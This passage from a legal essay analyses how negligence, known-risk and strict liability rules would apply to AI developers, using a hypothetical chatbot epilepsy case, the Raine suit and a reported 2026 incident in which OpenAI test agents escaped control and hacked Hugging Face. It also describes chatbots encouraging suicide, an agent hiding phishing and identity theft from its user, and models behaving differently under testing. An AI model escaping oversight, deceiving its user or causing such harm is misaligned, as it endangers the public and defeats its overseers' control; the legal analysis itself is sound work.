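Ramakrishnan concedes more on causation. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that a plaintiff who proves that a developer should have tested more must also prove that the extra tests would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody can trace what happened inside the model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. For example, when a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, courts may presume that the user would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998),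 a federal appeals court went further, holding that if an act is negligent because it raises the risk of a certain accident, and that accident then happens, a jury may find that the act caused it.

His malfunction doctrine, which would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, adapts a rule that many states already apply to defective products. He suggests several ways to define a malfunction:

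- the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong, such as fraud, if a person did it;
- it violated a clear and specific expectation of safety;
- it did something its developer specifically intended it not to do, or should have intended it not to do.

His main examples are a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide and one that confirms a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him. He thinks such behaviour strongly suggests that the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew about it and released the model anyway. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation, and the jury could find for the developer.

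The doctrine would also spare plaintiffs a search for expert witnesses. Ramakrishnan notes that few people outside the leading companies understand these models well. Many independent evaluators used to work at those companies, and may still own shares in them or have friends there.

One objection is that plaintiffs who don't have to prove carelessness have less reason to uncover what a company did, so the public learns less. He answers that the prospect of larger damages still gives them a reason to look. The complaint in the Raine case alleges that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers.

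### The epilepsy case under each approach

The invented patient had a seizure after following a chatbot's tapering schedule, which came with no warning to see a doctor. Under Bathaee's scale, a court would first decide who, if anyone, supervised the chatbot. It makes more sense to treat the chatbot as acting alone, because the patient had no way to check the model and nobody at the company reviewed the answer, although the developer could say that the patient made the final decision by following the advice. If the court considered medical advice a high-stakes use, the developer would be liable however careful it had been. If the court treated the chatbot as a general assistant with lower stakes, releasing a model that nobody understood could be enough to prove carelessness. Either way, the developer could not defend itself by saying that it had never foreseen this schedule.

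Now suppose the patient lives in Germany and the chatbot went on sale in January 2027. His transcript and hospital records would probably make the claim plausible, so the court could order the developer to hand over its tests on medication. If the developer refused, the court would presume a defect. If it complied, the patient might still be unable to show from the files why the model had left out the warning, but he would need to show only that a defect was likely. A seizure is a typical result of coming off such a drug too fast, which would help him prove causation. The developer could try to prove that the patient had ignored the schedule and stopped the drug all at once, or that he had told the chatbot his doctor approved. Neither argument would require it to explain the model's internals.

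Under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, the parties would argue about whether the model's answer was a malfunction. The answer is less extreme than encouraging suicide, and a friend who gave the same advice in good faith would not normally commit an intentional wrong. The patient would have a better argument that users expect a warning before they stop a drug that prevents seizures. He could also look for a company policy telling the model to refer such users to a doctor. If the judge agreed that the answer was a clear malfunction, the transcript alone would be enough to get the question of carelessness to the jury. Otherwise, the patient would need other evidence, such as a test that a reasonable developer would have run.

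The patient's position seems strongest under the EU directive, if the court accepts that the chatbot's advice can make it a defective product. He does not have to prove carelessness, and he gets help proving both the defect and the causal link. Bathaee's high-stakes rule would also relieve him of proving carelessness, but only if the court classified the chatbot as high-stakes. Ramakrishnan's doctrine helps him least, because this was a borderline failure. This is partly deliberate, because Ramakrishnan fears that if developers had to pay whenever someone harmed themselves with information about doses, they would make their models refuse too many useful questions.

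### Real understanding or a convincing explanation

Of the three approaches, Bathaee's gives developers the strongest reason to appear to understand their models. A company that persuades a court that its system is transparent faces the ordinary legal tests, which are harder for a plaintiff to meet. It might present a chart of the factors that influenced an answer, or an explanation generated by the model, and either could be wrong even if it is clear. A judge without technical training may not be able to tell, and the experts who could may have ties to the industry.

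Real understanding can also count against a developer on Bathaee's scale. He says that knowing how a transparent system works may help to prove either care or carelessness. The patient would have a better case if the developer had seen interpretability evidence before release that the chatbot represented the danger of stopping the drug but still left out the warning. In that case, a vague but reassuring explanation would be safer for the company than an accurate one.

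The EU presumptions depend on how hard it is for the claimant to prove the case, not on how well the developer understands its model. A developer that could explain exactly why its model left out the warning would still have sold a defective product. Understanding the model helps the developer mainly by letting it fix the model before anyone is hurt. A developer might still use a persuasive presentation to argue that its files were clear enough for the claimant to prove the case without a presumption. The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the company has, so a developer that never tested its model on questions about seizure drugs has no results to hand over. It does not escape liability that way, since the patient can still rely on the presumptions for complex products and obvious malfunctions.

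Under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, a developer gains little from a polished explanation, because the model's behaviour is enough to get the case to a jury. But if courts defined a malfunction only by what the developer intended, a company could protect itself by keeping its instructions to the model vague. He guards against this by also counting intentions that the developer was negligent not to have.

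Courts could also test an explanation by checking its predictions. Suppose the developer says its chatbot left out the warning because the patient had mentioned a doctor earlier in the conversation. An expert could remove that remark and run the conversation again 100 times. If the warning still failed to appear, the explanation would be wrong. Bathaee points out that an expert can experiment on a system only if someone has kept a copy of it as it was at the time.

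## The case for heavier liability when the developer knew of the risk

A developer that found 30 dangerous tapering schedules in 1,000 test conversations and released its chatbot anyway seems more to blame than one that never ran the test. Many legal doctrines also treat the first developer more harshly.

### Why knowledge makes the wrong worse

Criminal law has long ranked wrongdoers by what they knew. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template from which many American states have borrowed, treats someone who knows he will cause harm as more culpable than someone who consciously risks it, and both as more culpable than someone who overlooks a risk he should have noticed. A manager who reads in a test log that the model makes errors about epilepsy drugs and keeps the launch date has decided that the launch is worth the risk of someone having a seizure, whereas an engineer who never thought about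 epilepsy drugs was at most careless. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan go further and argue that nobody deserves criminal punishment for a risk he did not notice.

The developer with the log is also better placed to prevent the harm. It can make the chatbot refer these users to a doctor, then rerun the 1,000 conversations to see whether the change worked. A developer without the log would first have to work out which drugs and which kinds of conversation cause trouble. Knowledge therefore makes prevention easier, but running 1,000 conversations costs little, so a developer without the log could also have taken steps to prevent the harm.

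A known-risk rule also gives companies fair warning, because a developer that is liable for dangers it knew about can tell in advance what it has to fix. If it is liable for dangers it should have known about, it may learn which ones count only years later, from a jury that has already seen the harm. This concern has some force in AI, where testing methods change quickly and experts disagree about which tests a reasonable developer would run.

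The main difficulty is that people can be to blame for their own ignorance. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, because he has not read the medical journal that would have warned him. He does what he thinks best for the baby, so if he is to blame, it seems to be for his earlier decision not to read the journal. A developer that suspected its model answered drug questions badly, then cancelled the tests, looks much like one that knew. It is harder to say how much to blame a developer that never considered the risk, though a company whose chatbot gives medical advice to millions of people has little excuse for not considering it.

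### What the law counts as knowing

Securities law shows how much a scienter requirement can protect a careless defendant. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the head of a brokerage firm had stolen his customers' money and hidden the theft partly by forbidding anyone else to open his mail. The customers sued the firm's auditors, arguing that a proper audit would have uncovered the mail rule and then the fraud. The US Supreme Court ruled for the auditors. It held that carelessness is not enough to violate the main federal ban on securities fraud, which requires scienter, meaning an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Federal appeals courts have since held that some kinds of recklessness also count as scienter.

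An AI developer could benefit in the same way. Suppose it tells investors that its chatbot handles medical questions safely, and the share price falls when patients start having seizures. Investors would have a strong claim if executives had seen the 30 schedules. If nobody had tested the chatbot on medical questions, the executives could say they believed the statement, and the investors would have to show that making it without evidence was reckless. The executives would lose that defence if they had claimed to have run the tests, because they would have known that was false.

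Punitive damages depend on a similar question. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), California's Supreme Court let a crash victim seek them from a driver with a record of drunk driving who had allegedly driven drunk again. The victim had to show that the driver was aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them, but not that the driver foresaw that particular crash. In the epilepsy case, a manager who had read the log would have known that some users would probably get dangerous schedules, even if he could not have predicted which ones. The jury would then consider how he responded. If he had added a safeguard that cut the dangerous schedules from 30 to two, the patient would struggle to show conscious disregard, even though the safeguard had not protected him.

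The log could help the patient win a large punitive award on top of his compensation. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the jury awarded him $200,000 in compensation, including his $80,000 hospital bill, a ratio of nine to one would still give him another $1.8 million.

The doctrine of wilful blindness stops some defendants from escaping liability by deliberately avoiding knowledge. The leading case is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, using one bought in Hong Kong that had no US patent markings. The subsidiary then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. SEB sued the subsidiary for inducing others to infringe SEB's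 patent, a claim that requires knowledge of the infringement.

The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness could take the place of knowledge if the defendant met two conditions:

1. it believed that there was a high probability that the fact existed;
2. it took deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The fryer company met both parts of the Supreme Court's test. But the Court rejected the lower court's looser test, which had asked only whether the company was deliberately indifferent to a known risk that a patent existed. Under the Supreme Court's test, a person is not wilfully blind if they merely know of a substantial risk, which is recklessness, or if they should have known of it but did not, which is negligence.

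An AI developer would probably meet the test if its safety chief wrote, "It almost certainly gives out tapering schedules, so cancel the drug tests until after launch." A developer that never suspected a problem fails the first condition, and it can hardly have avoided learning a fact it never thought about. The doctrine also doesn't cover a developer whose engineers suspected a problem but never got round to testing for it.

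Whether a developer knew of a risk depends heavily on how broadly a court defines the fact it must have known. Any competent developer believes that its chatbot probably makes some dangerous mistakes about medicines, but far fewer will have a belief about whether it gets dosing schedules wrong for one seizure drug. Plaintiffs would therefore want to define the fact broadly and developers narrowly. *Global-Tech* gives limited help, because the fact in that case was whether a patent covered a fryer, which has no broader or narrower version.

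### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company knows things only through its people, and American law has no single rule for whose knowledge counts. Ordinary agency law treats a company as knowing whatever an employee learns that matters to his job, even if he never tells his manager. Under that rule, a developer can have actual knowledge of a risk because one junior engineer read the log.

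California is stricter about punitive damages. To get them from a company, a plaintiff must tie the conscious disregard to an officer, director or "managing agent". In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the state's Supreme Court limited managing agents to employees with substantial independent authority over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy. The head of safety might qualify, but the junior engineer almost certainly would not. If the engineer kept the log to himself, the patient could use it to prove negligence but would probably get no punitive damages.

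In a large company, knowledge of a risk may also be divided among employees. One engineer may know that the chatbot writes schedules for tapering off medication, another that its safeguards fail in long conversations, and a product manager that thousands of people with epilepsy use it. None of them knows how dangerous the combination is. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved an instruction telling the jury to treat a bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. The bank had failed to report a customer who repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The court feared that companies could otherwise avoid liability by dividing up their work.

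Another appeals court refused to go that far in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The government had accused a contractor of knowingly submitting false claims, and the court held that the government could not prove scienter by combining pieces of innocent knowledge. The patient's chance of winning might therefore depend on whether a court asks only what the company knew or asks whether it had a guilty state of mind.

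AI developers also keep large logs that no employee has read. An unread log would not normally give a company actual knowledge, though a court might find that the company had reason to know what was in it. The case is harder when an automated monitor flags a conversation as dangerous and no one opens the alert. The company built the monitor to detect this kind of danger, so it seems odd to treat the company as ignorant. But conscious disregard of a risk is a human state of mind, and it is hard to show that anyone had it if nobody saw the alert.

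### Raine v. OpenAI

The Raine case raises most of these questions. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in California on 26 August 2025, and Ramakrishnan lists their suit among the first major batch of tort cases about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The parents allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to one week in order to launch it the day before a Google event. They also allege that Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

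Cutting tests short is evidence of negligence, whether or not anyone knew of the risk. The allegation about Altman could matter more for punitive damages, because he is an officer of the company. But the parents would have to prove that staff warned him the model might encourage a suicidal teenager, because a general request for another month of testing would not show that he knew of that danger.

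The parents also rely on OpenAI's logs. They allege that its monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nothing ended the conversations. If that is true, the company had a record of the danger while Adam was alive, but the parents might still have to show that a person knew about it. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, saying that OpenAI had weakened its rules on conversations about suicide before Adam's death. This allegation would avoid the problem of proving that a person saw the alerts, since somebody must have decided to change the rules.

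OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer of November 2025. It said that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that the model had passed thorough mental health tests. This claim bears on both negligence and knowledge, because a good result suggests that the company took care and that its executives had no reason to expect this failure. But if the tests covered only short conversations, they would be much weaker evidence of how the model would respond to a teenager who talked to it for months.

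### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while experimenting with its models, and notes that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

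Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable developer would have expected, but the claim that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous depends on what its staff actually believed. The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. Staff could have consciously disregarded the risk only if they noticed those signs, and were at most careless if they missed them.

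According to California, OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. That would be a good defence under a strict known-risk rule, but California presents it as evidence of "alarming gaps" in the company's monitoring.

California's claims against OpenAI do not depend entirely on whether the company knew of the risk. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants an injunction, repayment of people's losses and penalties of $2,500 per violation. California's unfair competition law does not generally require proof that a company meant to break it, but a judge who sets the penalty must consider how wilful the misconduct was. Knowledge may matter more to the nuisance claim. In litigation over lead paint, California courts held manufacturers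 liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous.

OpenAI will find it harder to claim ignorance of the risk in later attacks. The state alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its agents could act like that. Smalley reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded to the suit by saying California was singling the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. If that is true, every major lab now knows of the risk, which gives Kajunju's argument some support.

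Still, a developer can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that a particular test is likely to let them out. Eighty losses of control would make another likely in the next test if they came from 100 tests, but not if they came from a million. OpenAI also says that it has strengthened its safeguards since July, published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. A company that learns of a danger and does its best to fix it has not disregarded the danger, even if another agent escapes.

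### What the senators propose

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits such attacks poorly because it requires proof of what the defendant knew. Johnson explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not consider charges under the current law. But the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the reports on the attack would read like an indictment with a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

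Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that a private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September under California's equivalent computer-access law, seeking an injunction instead of damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Most offences in that law also require a person to act knowingly, so the group may face the same obstacle.

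The Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law than write new rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Weil warned that under that approach, agents could do things that would be crimes for a human, with nobody liable. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close that gap with an AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley's plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal hacking penalties to both (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, still described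 it as a plan.

The bill's test for developers seems broader than the word "reckless" suggests. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if he knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Constructive knowledge would therefore be enough, so a developer that had never checked whether its agent could hack could be liable without suspecting that it could, which would not be possible under *Global-Tech*.

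That makes the bill harder to evade but weakens the moral case for it. Murphy said executives could go to prison if their products caused damage. It is much harder to justify imprisoning someone for a danger he should have noticed than for one he knew about, and Alexander and Ferzan would reject the former outright. Hawley's summary at the hearing, "if you break it, you pay for it", is closer to strict liability than to a standard based on what the developer knew or should have known.

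### The shield in Illinois SB 3444

A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 would have limited AI developers' liability based on what they knew. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

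PPC Land (2026) sets out the definitions. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. It must have come about in one of two ways:

- through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- through the model acting without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

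The shield would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing. The epilepsy patient could still sue for negligence, because his injury is far too small to count as a critical harm.

The threshold was odd because a careless developer whose agent seriously injured 99 people would have faced ordinary negligence claims from all of them, but could have been protected against all 100 claims if the agent had seriously injured one more. The list of crimes was also odd. It included offences that a human can commit through negligence, so the bill would have excused a developer's carelessness where similar carelessness by a human could be criminal.

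OpenAI supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified for it, arguing that a patchwork of inconsistent state rules could create friction without improving safety much. A spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). That was an overstatement, because reckless developers would have stayed liable. Anthropic backed another bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for certain harms to children.

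OpenAI then moved away from defending the shield. PPC Land reports that by mid-April the company was telling Politico it wanted a consistent safety framework with penalties for non-compliance like those in California and New York. The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, wrote that the final version was "highly unlikely" to give developers sweeping relief. Illinois has since enacted a law on frontier models. One advocacy group said 90% of the people it polled in the state opposed exempting AI companies from liability, though SB 3444 would have exempted them only in part.

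To see whom the shield would have helped, suppose an AI agent breaks into a water utility on its own initiative and changes the chemical dosing, making 150 people seriously ill. This is plausible. 葉 reports that at the Senate hearing, an executive of the security company Dragos described a model that had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network. Assume also that the developer has published the required documents and that its choices caused the harm.

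| What the developer did | Ordinary negligence | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw its agent attack water systems in tests and released it unchanged | Liable | Probably liable, because it was reckless |
| Strongly suspected the danger and cancelled the tests | Liable | Probably liable, because it consciously took the risk |
| Never considered the danger, though a reasonable developer would have tested for it | Liable | Probably protected |
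| Ran every reasonable test and found nothing | Not liable | Protected |

The shield mainly helps the developer that never considered the danger. The careful developer did not need it, and the two that knew of the danger or strongly suspected it would probably lose it. Any known-risk rule has this weakness, which is one reason Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages developers from investigating risks.

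The careless developer's protection would depend on what "recklessly" means. Illinois's criminal code requires conscious disregard, which would not cover a danger that nobody at the company had thought of. But Illinois courts have also said that "wilful and wanton" conduct, a civil wrong, can include recklessly failing to discover a danger that ordinary care would have revealed. If a court read "recklessly" that way, the developer could lose its protection when the danger was obvious enough.

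The publication requirement might have forced some developers to look for risks, since a developer that had tested nothing would have had little to publish. The protocol had to summarise how the developer tested for foreseeable critical harms, whether outsiders helped assess the risks and how it monitored models after release. The transparency report had to summarise the results. But a developer that had tested its agent only for help with biological weapons could have completed both documents without mentioning water systems, and could have blacked out passages to protect trade secrets. Munis reports that the bill had no means of enforcing its requirement for a public safety plan.

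A developer could also have skipped the protocol for a new model if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in abilities or risks from one already evaluated. The word "reasonably" would have stopped it from relying on pure ignorance, but a developer that ran few tests on the new model would have had fewer differences to explain. The bill also let a developer comply by agreeing to give a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation, which offered better protection against ignorance. Government testers might then have found the danger to water systems even if the developer had never thought to look for it.

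## The case for liability that ignores what the developer knew

The Illinois bill could have protected a developer that never considered whether its agent might attack a water utility. Under strict liability, that developer would have to compensate the 150 people who fell ill, as would one that saw the attacks in tests and released the agent anyway. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who doubts that plaintiffs can prove extra testing would have prevented their injuries, wants strict liability for the most advanced AI.

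### Risks that remain after reasonable care

Weil's 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI with blasting dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American law calls such activities abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and can do great harm even when people take care. If the tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, the owner pays, however strong the cage was. Weil argues that courts should treat "creating powerful new intelligent systems that we do not understand" the same way.

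Weil thinks a negligence case is too narrow for this kind of risk. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether he needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects courts to ask AI developers only whether they followed established safety practices. If a developer runs all the standard tests, and a criminal then gets around the model's safeguards and uses it for a huge internet scam, Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

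Weil's 2026 manuscript *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* extends the argument to failures that nobody knows how to avoid. Ramakrishnan quotes its description of "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". Weil argues that if no known precaution would have worked, the plaintiff cannot point to one the developer should have taken, so the negligence claim fails.

Under strict liability, the developer would still decide when to release its model, but it would pay if the model caused harm. Weil says the responsible choice may be to wait until safeguards, or tools for understanding a model's internal workings, have improved. Russell would have a regulator enforce that wait. Weil expects the prospect of paying for harm to be enough to make developers wait, and thinks it would also push them to invent better safety methods, whereas negligence law requires them only to use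 established ones.

Henson (2024) also argues, in *I AM BECOME DEATH, THE DESTROYER OF WORLDS*, that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit that they do not know what it can do. Days after news of the attack on Hugging Face, Porcaro (2026) called for the same rule in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, arguing that developers cannot remove all of the risk to digital infrastructure.

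Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a product can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. That answers Weil's argument when a model is plainly too dangerous to release. It helps victims less when a model does a lot of good and carries a small risk nobody can remove, because a jury could reasonably find that the developer was right to release it.

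### Why ignorance seems to stop paying

Suppose the two chatbot developers, one with a log of dangerous tapering schedules and one that never tested, each cause ten seizures that cost patients $200,000 apiece. Under strict liability each owes $2 million, so the second developer saves nothing by having no log. The first could use its log to fix the chatbot, and if the repair prevented eight of the seizures, that developer would owe $1.6 million less. Knowing about the danger therefore saves a developer money, as long as the tests and the repair cost less than the harm they prevent.

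The epilepsy patient might not benefit from Weil's version, though. A person who engages in an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable only for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous, so a tiger's owner would probably not be strictly liable to a visitor who tripped over the sleeping animal. The developer could argue that a mistake about a drug is an ordinary error, unrelated to the dangers that set frontier AI apart. Weil is also more concerned about third parties than about users, who can at least switch to another chatbot.

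Understanding could also matter under Weil's definition. If the activity is abnormally dangerous partly because nobody understands the systems, a developer that did understand its model could ask to be judged under ordinary negligence. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a more explicit exception. It would apply strict liability to AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous, with safe harbours that return weaker systems to ordinary liability. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so their liability could still depend on what they knew.

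Weil helped design a narrower rule, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which he defends in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides this from the user. Under the bill, the victims would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The original developer would then be liable, regardless of what it knew.

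The bill also deals with torts that require intent. If a court would infer intent from a human's behaviour, it would presume that the AI had the same intent, unless the developer could rebut the presumption. This is one way to handle a case like Bathaee's trading program, where nobody at the bank intended the spoofing.

A New Jersey bill would help the epilepsy patient more, because it would impose strict liability on chatbot providers (The National Law Review, *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*). In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

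### Dangers that nobody could have known

Courts have already argued over whether a company should pay for a danger that nobody could have discovered. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers with asbestos diseases and the families of workers who had died sued asbestos companies for failing to warn of the danger. The companies said the danger had been unknowable when they sold the asbestos. New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled that this was no defence, even if it was true.

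The court reasoned that companies could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that juries would struggle to work out what scientists could have discovered decades earlier. It added that what can be known depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research. This last reason applies well to AI, because the companies that build frontier models also do much of the research into how they work. If it were a complete defence that nobody could have known of a danger, these companies could strengthen their defence by doing less of that research.

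The same court retreated two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about a woman whose teeth had turned grey because of an antibiotic she took as a child. The court held that the manufacturer had to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, and it confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. But it made the manufacturer prove that the knowledge had been unavailable, which would be hard for an AI developer that had done no research.

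California's Supreme Court let asbestos companies argue that a danger was unknowable in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991). In 1998 the Restatement limited claims over designs and warnings to foreseeable risks. So in much of the United States, treating a chatbot as a product would not make its developer liable for a truly unknowable danger.

The European Union's development-risk defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that this means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the producer itself knew or what other firms in its industry usually did. The 2024 Product Liability Directive keeps this objective test but extends the relevant period for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a developer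 that runs a chatbot on its own servers cannot rely on the state of knowledge at launch.

The defence would almost certainly fail in the epilepsy case, because anyone could have asked the chatbot about seizure drugs. It is more plausible for a model that behaves well in every test and then does something dangerous, but an English case suggests that it could fail there too. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people had caught hepatitis C from blood and blood products. For part of the period, no test could identify the infected bags, but the High Court rejected the defence because the blood authorities knew that some bags would be infected. AI developers likewise know that a model may behave differently during testing, though a court might require them to have known about a more specific defect.

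The word "accessible" may leave a gap. If a rival company had discovered how to detect the danger but kept the method secret, the developer could say that the knowledge was not accessible to it.

### How far strict liability should reach

In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's Supreme Court doubted that manufacturers could insure against the unknowable dangers of every product that might be used with their own. Ramakrishnan thinks a general rule of strict liability would create the same difficulty for frontier developers, because people can use their models for almost anything. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet and steal the contents. It seems wrong to hold the developer liable just because its model taught programming well.

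Ramakrishnan's fear that models would refuse too many useful questions is part of a broader objection. The public gets many of the benefits of AI without paying the developer for them, so a developer that must pay for all the harm may also hold back useful models. Ramakrishnan suspects that liability has already driven some vaccines off the market. Weil would solve this problem with grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan answers that even a generously subsidised company would still gain by making its model refuse a risky coding question, unless the subsidy rewarded that particular answer. He seems right about everyday questions, but his objection is weaker for requests for help with making pathogens, because the public loses much less when a model refuses them.

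Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities would avoid most of this problem, but someone would have to decide which capabilities qualify. A model that can attack a power grid by itself might, but one that finds flaws in software is a harder case because it helps defenders as well as attackers. Judges would also have to stretch existing doctrine. They have generally refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to people who sell dangerous things such as guns, and the latest Restatement excludes activities in common usage. A legislature could avoid stretching the doctrine by passing a law.

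In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes a federal scheme, modelled on workers' compensation, under which manufacturers and companies that deploy AI would pay for all physical injuries arising from its use. The epilepsy patient would get fixed benefits without having to sue. The scheme would not cover financial advice, because companies could not insure against a market crash that hurts many customers at once.

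Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave even the people it protects worse off. If the patient's health insurer had covered his $80,000 hospital bill, the developer's insurance would cover a loss that was already insured, and customers would pay for the duplication through higher prices. Logue sees a different problem. Health insurers do not charge people more for relying on risky AI products, so customers have no financial reason to demand safer ones.

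### Why evidence could still hurt the developer

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault only for compensatory damages. Ramakrishnan points out that if a log shows the company knew of the danger, the company could still owe punitive damages, and a jury might award more for pain and suffering. So the developer with 30 dangerous schedules on file could still pay far more than the one that never looked. Lawmakers could abolish punitive damages, but he thinks much would be lost, because compensation alone can be too weak a deterrent.

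He also argues that strict liability makes it riskier for a developer to collect evidence of causation. Admitting that its model caused an injury nearly decides a strict liability case, whereas a careful developer can admit the same thing in a negligence case and still win.

Suppose a developer can either keep its model on its own servers, where it logs every use, or publish the weights. These figures are invented:

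| | Own servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cyberattack causing $1 billion of damage | 1% | 3% |
| Chance that victims can trace the attack to the model | 90% | 20% |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $30 million |
| Expected payout under strict liability | $9 million | $6 million |

Strict liability would make publishing the model's weights $3 million cheaper than keeping the model on the developer's own servers, even though publishing is more dangerous. Under negligence, a developer that took care and kept the model on its servers would owe nothing, while one that published the weights without good reason would still face the $6 million. But this problem depends on how easily victims can trace the harm. The epilepsy patient has his own transcript, so the developer would gain little by not recording the conversation.

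Strict liability may also leave the public less informed by making claims easier to win. Jacob and Shapira (2022) argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* that third parties learn from negligence suits which companies are risky, and that those companies then lose business. Under strict liability, the patient's lawyers could win without finding out who cancelled the drug tests, and other customers would probably want to know that.

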